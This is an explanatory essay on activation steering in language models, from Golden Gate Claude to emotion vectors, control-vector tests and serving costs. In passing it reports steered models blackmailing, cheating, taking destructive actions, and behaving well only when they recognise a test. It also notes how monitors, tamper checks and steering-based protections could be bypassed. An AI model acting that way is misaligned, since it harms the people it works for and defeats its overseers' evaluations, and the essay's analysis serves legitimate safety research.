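In May 2024, Anthropic let anyone talk to a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. Researchers had turned up the model's SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*, 2024). When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It also wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, asked for names for a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

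Anthropic called this "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with prompting and fine-tuning. The edit was precise in that it changed activations along one chosen direction, but its effects were much less precise, since the bridge turned up in most replies, relevant or not. Such replies would score poorly on AxBench for not answering the request, which may partly explain why SAE steering did badly there despite this successful demonstration.

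The demonstration also depended on finding a good strength. In *Eiffel Tower Llama*, dlouapre tried to build a similar model from an open one and found that only a narrow range of strengths worked. The best strength was about half the typical length of an activation at the edited layer. If an activation has length 10 and the added vector has length 5 and is at right angles to it, the sum has length 11.2, and the original activation's length is still 89 per cent of that. If the added vector had length 20, the figure would be only 45 per cent.

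### Anthropic's test of feature steering

Five months later, Anthropic tested whether steering could reduce social bias in the same model without making it less capable. The researchers used BBQ, a set of questions that invite stereotyped answers, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They limited the steering strength to between −5 and 5, a range in which the model retained its general knowledge.

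Some features did roughly what their labels suggested. Turning up one for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, and one for left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47 per cent. Other results were harder to predict:

- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent, although one might have expected awareness of bias to lower it. It also raised the age bias score by 13 per cent.
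- The feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent. A feature that was actually about immigration changed it by only 3.9 per cent.

Anthropic explains the gender result by saying that the steered model may have overemphasised gender. The feature's label also describes only the topic of the text that activates it, not whether turning it up makes the model more or less biased.

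Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias in all nine categories measured. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3 per cent. A separate feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32 to 50 per cent, which Anthropic takes as a sign of neutrality. This figure alone is weak evidence, because a model that guessed at random would also give anti-abortion answers 50 per cent of the time if each question has two options.

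The test covered 29 out of millions of features and included no open-ended conversations. In a small trial, prompting had side effects similar to those of steering. Anthropic concluded that anyone deploying a feature-steered model should evaluate it carefully first.

### Emotion vectors

Since then, Anthropic has used steering mostly to study its own models before release and described the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Steering shows whether a direction found by a probe or an SAE affects what the model does.

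The most disputed examples are emotion vectors. *Emotion Concepts in LLMs*, a summary of Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports 171 of them. Adding the vector for desperation made the model more likely to resort to blackmail or cheat on a task. According to hugobowne's *Emotion Probes*, Anthropic finds these vectors by recording residual-stream activations while the model processes synthetic stories whose characters experience a given emotion.

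Anthropic used the vectors again for Claude Mythos Preview, whose *System Card* (2026) came out in April. This time, steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering towards negative emotions reduced them, according to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*. The same notes describe an SAE about two thirds of the way through the network, with features such as "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features mattered for a particular action.

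The results for the two models seem to conflict, because desperation is a negative emotion and it made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse. But the models are different, and so are the kinds of misbehaviour tested. Negative emotions also differ from one another. Desperation might make a model take risks to finish a task, while worry might make it stop and check. Whatever the explanation, whether an emotion is positive or negative doesn't reliably predict whether steering towards it is safe.

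Some researchers hope to detect dangerous behaviour by monitoring emotion vectors while a model works. A monitor that checks only for signs of distress, such as a surge of desperation, would miss any damage the model does in what looks like a cheerful state. The steering results can't show which activations normally come before a dangerous act, because the experimenters forced the activations up themselves.

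What the vectors represent is also disputed. A direction computed from stories about desperate people could track a state of the model, the state of whichever character it is writing, or just the words and plots that go with desperation. Adding the vector would probably change behaviour in all three cases. For example, a model pushed towards text about desperate people may write its next action as a desperate person would. Steering is therefore evidence that these directions influence behaviour, but not that the model feels anything.

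The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic also uses emotion probes to assess the welfare of its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check the model's self-reports against evidence about its internal states. Emotion probes are one source of such evidence, but they are useful for this only if they track the model's own state.

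### Tests with control vectors

Developers also use steering to find out whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. They weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way made it mention less often that it might be in a test. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's finding that one vector increased misaligned behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6, while the other vectors and random controls had much smaller effects. The UK AI Security Institute then repeated the approach on the open model GLM-5, as described in a machine-written summary, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*. A control vector made from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf reportedly changed how often the model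 resorted to blackmail in a simulated scenario about as much as a vector designed for the purpose. The team still thought that Anthropic had probably found a real effect, but advised caution about safety claims based on steering.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector usually has only a small component along any direction the network relies on. A vector made from two real sentences, such as the bookshelf vector, lies among directions in which activations actually vary, so it may disturb the model much more. An effect that is large compared with those of random vectors may therefore be unremarkable for a meaningful vector.

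*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) counts a vector's effect only if it lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the effects of random directions. The researchers also removed from each vector a "shortcut" component tied to particular words. For vectors built from task instructions, this removed almost all the effect on the model's behaviour at every strength, but little of the effect on how the model described itself. A vector can therefore pass a strict comparison with random vectors and have a large, repeatable effect on behaviour mainly because of the wording of the prompts that produced it.

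A better control tests a specific alternative explanation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed anything. The vectors might have made the model more inclined to say yes to any question, so the researchers also added them while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It did not say yes more often. For the GLM-5 experiment, the equivalent would be to compute vectors from many unrelated sentence pairs, scale all the vectors to the same length, and check whether the effect of the vector of interest stands out from the others.

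### Steering in a public product

The clearest case of planned production use is a safeguard that Anthropic announced when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The plan, which lasted about two days, covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original text, quoted by Willison (2026), the safeguard would make Claude less effective through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors or parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Claude would still answer, and the user would not know that the safeguard had been applied. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

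The secrecy caused an outcry. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (Understanding AI) quotes researcher Nathan Lambert, who called the plan "appalling", and describes fears that it would hamper academic research. In a statement to WIRED, relayed by Willison, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. By June 11, it had revised the system card. In Anthropic's apps, requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an older Claude Opus model, and the user receives a notice.

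The original text listed steering vectors as one of several possible methods, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever used steering on a customer's request. The revised card gives no measurements of how well the hidden version worked. The episode does show that a leading developer considered steering practical enough to name as a safeguard for a widely used model.

Little other documentation exists of steering in lasting public services. The interpretability company Goodfire has developed a feature-steering method called Auto Steer. The post *Mind the Coherence Gap* compares it with prompting on a Llama model and reports trouble keeping the text coherent. People who run open models themselves can download ready-made vectors, such as the *GLM 5 control vectors*, one of which pushes the model towards nihilism.

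Research has grown much faster than documented use. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of the main language-processing conferences and NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Abstracts containing "steer" rose from 3 in 2020 to 188 in 2025, though 1,795 mentioned prompting in 2025. (The search matched words, so some of these papers may be about something else.)

### Access and code

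To edit activations, an engineer needs access to the model's internals while it runs. Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware has this access and can add code to make the edits. A customer who sends text to a closed model over the internet can edit its activations only if the provider builds in a way to do so.

The *GLM 5 control vectors* show that changing a large model's activations can be simple. Each vector is a small file. The user lists the files and their strengths in the command that starts the server, and the software adds the vectors on every forward pass. One version of the software can also load a vector into a running server with a short command that gives its file name and strength.

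Very large models are harder to edit because they don't fit on one processor. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a typical workstation graphics card holds 48. Engineers therefore often use tensor parallelism, which gives each card a slice of every large weight matrix. Each card calculates part of a layer's output, and the cards then add these parts together.

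An activation edit has to account for this division. Suppose four cards produce 1, 2, 0 and 1 for one entry of the output, which sum to 4, and the engineer wants to add 3. If the code adds 3 on each card before the parts are summed, the result is 16 instead of 7. The code has to make the edit after the sum, and make the same edit on every card that keeps a copy of the result, or the copies will differ.

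In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (April 2026), Desai, Huang and Zhu described software that steers models split in this way. They ran five models on four 48-gigabyte cards and added a vector to the attention output of one layer. They measured how a model's preference for a target answer changed with the vector's strength, using multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, self-awareness and power-seeking. The slope in the table is the average change in preference per unit of strength.

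| Model | Tokens per second | Slope at "layer 35" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.2 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.0 | 0.72 |

The 70-billion-weight model responded to steering at least as well as the smaller ones, but the figures need checking. Llama-3.1-8B has only 32 layers, so its result cannot come from layer 35. A caption beside the speeds still includes a reminder to replace "dummy values" with measured results. The largest model also ran almost as fast as one with about a ninth of its weights on the same hardware, which is odd. Desai and colleagues claim speeds of 20 to 100 tokens per second, but the highest average in their tables is 28.5.

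They also write that steering doesn't slow the models down, but they don't report how fast the models ran without it. Their headline result, a 41-fold speed-up, is for a different task, reading activations at every layer. It compares their software with an older tool that had to rerun the model repeatedly.

The edit requires little computation. For each token, adding a vector of 8,192 numbers at all 80 layers of the large Llama model takes 655,360 additions, while the model performs roughly 70 billion multiplications. Any serious slowdown would have to come from how the edit interacts with the serving software, for example if it breaks up steps that the software normally runs together. An operator would need to measure the same system's speed with and without the edit, at the usual number of simultaneous users.

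### Vectors, settings and updates

The vectors also need little storage. At two bytes per number, a vector for one layer of that model takes 16 kilobytes, and a full set for all 80 layers takes 1.3 megabytes. The operator has to record each vector's settings: the model version, the layer, the token positions, the strength, and whether the vector has length one. If any of these is wrong, the same vector can have a different effect or none. Desai and colleagues, for example, found that steering in the 70-billion-weight model was much weaker at layer 25 than at layer 35.

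Steering also affects the key-value cache. Services often process a long set of shared instructions once and reuse the cached keys and values for many users. If a steering vector also applies to those instructions, it changes the keys and values in the layers above the edit, so users with different steering settings can't share them. In LLaMA-3-8B, 2,000 tokens of instructions take up about 262 megabytes of cache. An edit halfway up the network would require a separate 131 megabytes for each setting. The operator can avoid this by steering only the tokens after the shared instructions, but the effect may be weaker.

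Vectors need to be tested again after every update to the model. Each vector is specific to the weights it came from, and further training can change how the model represents a concept. An outdated vector causes no error message, because the software will add any vector of the right length, but it may do nothing or change the model's behavior in an unintended way. The limits used in capping also need retesting, because they depend on the usual range of activations.

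Because researchers have measured side effects from steering, an operator should test general ability, refusal of harmful requests and a range of other behaviours as well as the target behaviour, at the exact strength and positions planned for use. If the service also uses a probe to decide when to steer, the operator has to test the probe too, including on languages and topics absent from its training data.

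### Protecting the edit

Anyone who can change a steering file can change the model's behaviour for every user. For example, reversing the sign of a vector that makes a model more honest may make it less honest. The usual check for tampering with the weight file would not detect this, because the weights stay the same. The operator therefore has to protect the vectors and settings as carefully as the weights, and log which edits were active for each request. A server that can load new vectors while running also needs strict limits on who can load them.

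Logs also matter for accountability. Ostermann and colleagues warn that edits an operator can switch on and off make it harder to tell who or what was responsible for an answer. If a steered model gives dangerous advice, an investigator who runs the same prompt without the vector may get a harmless reply. Without a record of the edit, the original answer would look like a random mistake.

### Compared with weight edits

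Ostermann and colleagues rate ways of adapting a model on eight criteria. In the table, + means that studies commonly show that a method meets the criterion, − means that they report its failure to do so as a limitation or drawback, and 0 means that the evidence is mixed or thin.

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Steering with a difference between averages | Steering with a trained edit | Steering with an SAE |
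|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | 0 | + | + |
| Specificity | 0 | − | 0 | + | + | + |
| Little computation | + | − | + | + | 0 | − |
| Little data | + | − | 0 | + | 0 | − |
| Combination | + | − | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ease of use | + | − | − | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

They describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the ratings for steering look too high. Steering gets a plus for specificity partly because it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by only 2 to 4 per cent. That test would not detect most of the 22 to 33 side effects that Ong and colleagues found for a typical vector. Simple steering vectors get a plus for reliability on inputs like those used to build them. Even on such inputs, Tan and colleagues found sets of questions where steering pushed almost half the answers the wrong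 way.

Ostermann and colleagues rate steering and LoRA as reversible and full fine-tuning as not reversible. The last rating is debatable. They write that undoing full fine-tuning requires retraining from the base model, but an operator who has kept the original weights can load them again. This is slower and takes more storage than removing a steering vector, since the weights of a large model take up 140 gigabytes and a steering vector takes up kilobytes.

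Switching off either kind of edit partway through a conversation doesn't immediately restore the model's original behavior, because the cache and the text already written still carry the edit's effects. The software can rebuild the cache by processing the conversation again, but the text remains unless someone deletes it.

Ostermann and colleagues give LoRA a plus and steering a 0 on combination, but elsewhere in the paper they call it challenging to combine several LoRA corrections cleanly. The basic difficulty is the same for both, because the outputs of two LoRA corrections add up as steering vectors do and can cancel just as easily. Suppose one steering vector, (1, 0), makes a model more formal and another, (−0.6, 0.8), makes it more friendly. Their sum is (0.4, 0.8), so the second cancels 60 per cent of the first. With caps, the order also matters. Capping a component at 1 and then adding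 3 can leave it at 4, while adding first and then capping keeps it at or below 1.

The next table covers some questions that matter to anyone running a service but are missing from the ratings. It compares adding a vector at inference time with two forms of weight edit. The calculations are for one vector of 4,096 entries and one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

| | Vector added live | LoRA kept separate, rank 16 | Weight edit merged into the model |
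|---|---|---|---|
| Extra work per token | 4,096 additions | About 131,000 multiplications | None |
| A different setting for each user | One vector per request | One pair of small matrices per request | One copy of the edited weights per setting |
| Change of strength | Change one number | Change one number | Calculate and load new weights |
| Software needed | Code that edits activations | Code that applies the correction | Standard software |

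Live steering has its clearest advantage over a merged edit when users need different settings. A server usually processes many users' requests together with a single copy of the weights. It can add a different vector to each user's activations in the same pass, so one person gets terse answers and another gets detailed ones. Separate LoRA corrections also allow this, but they require more arithmetic. If every user should always get the same behaviour, the advantage disappears, and the operator may prefer to fold the vector into the weights.

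Who can remove an edit depends on who has the model. With a closed model, the provider controls both live steering and edits merged into the weights, and users may be unable to detect either. The original Fable 5 safeguard, for example, could have used steering or fine-tuning without users being told. The two methods differ more when the model is open. If a developer relies on live steering to stop a model from helping with harmful requests and then publishes the weights, anyone can remove the protection by running the model without the steering code. A merged edit is included in the published weights, though a skilled user can train it away or counteract it with a steering vector.
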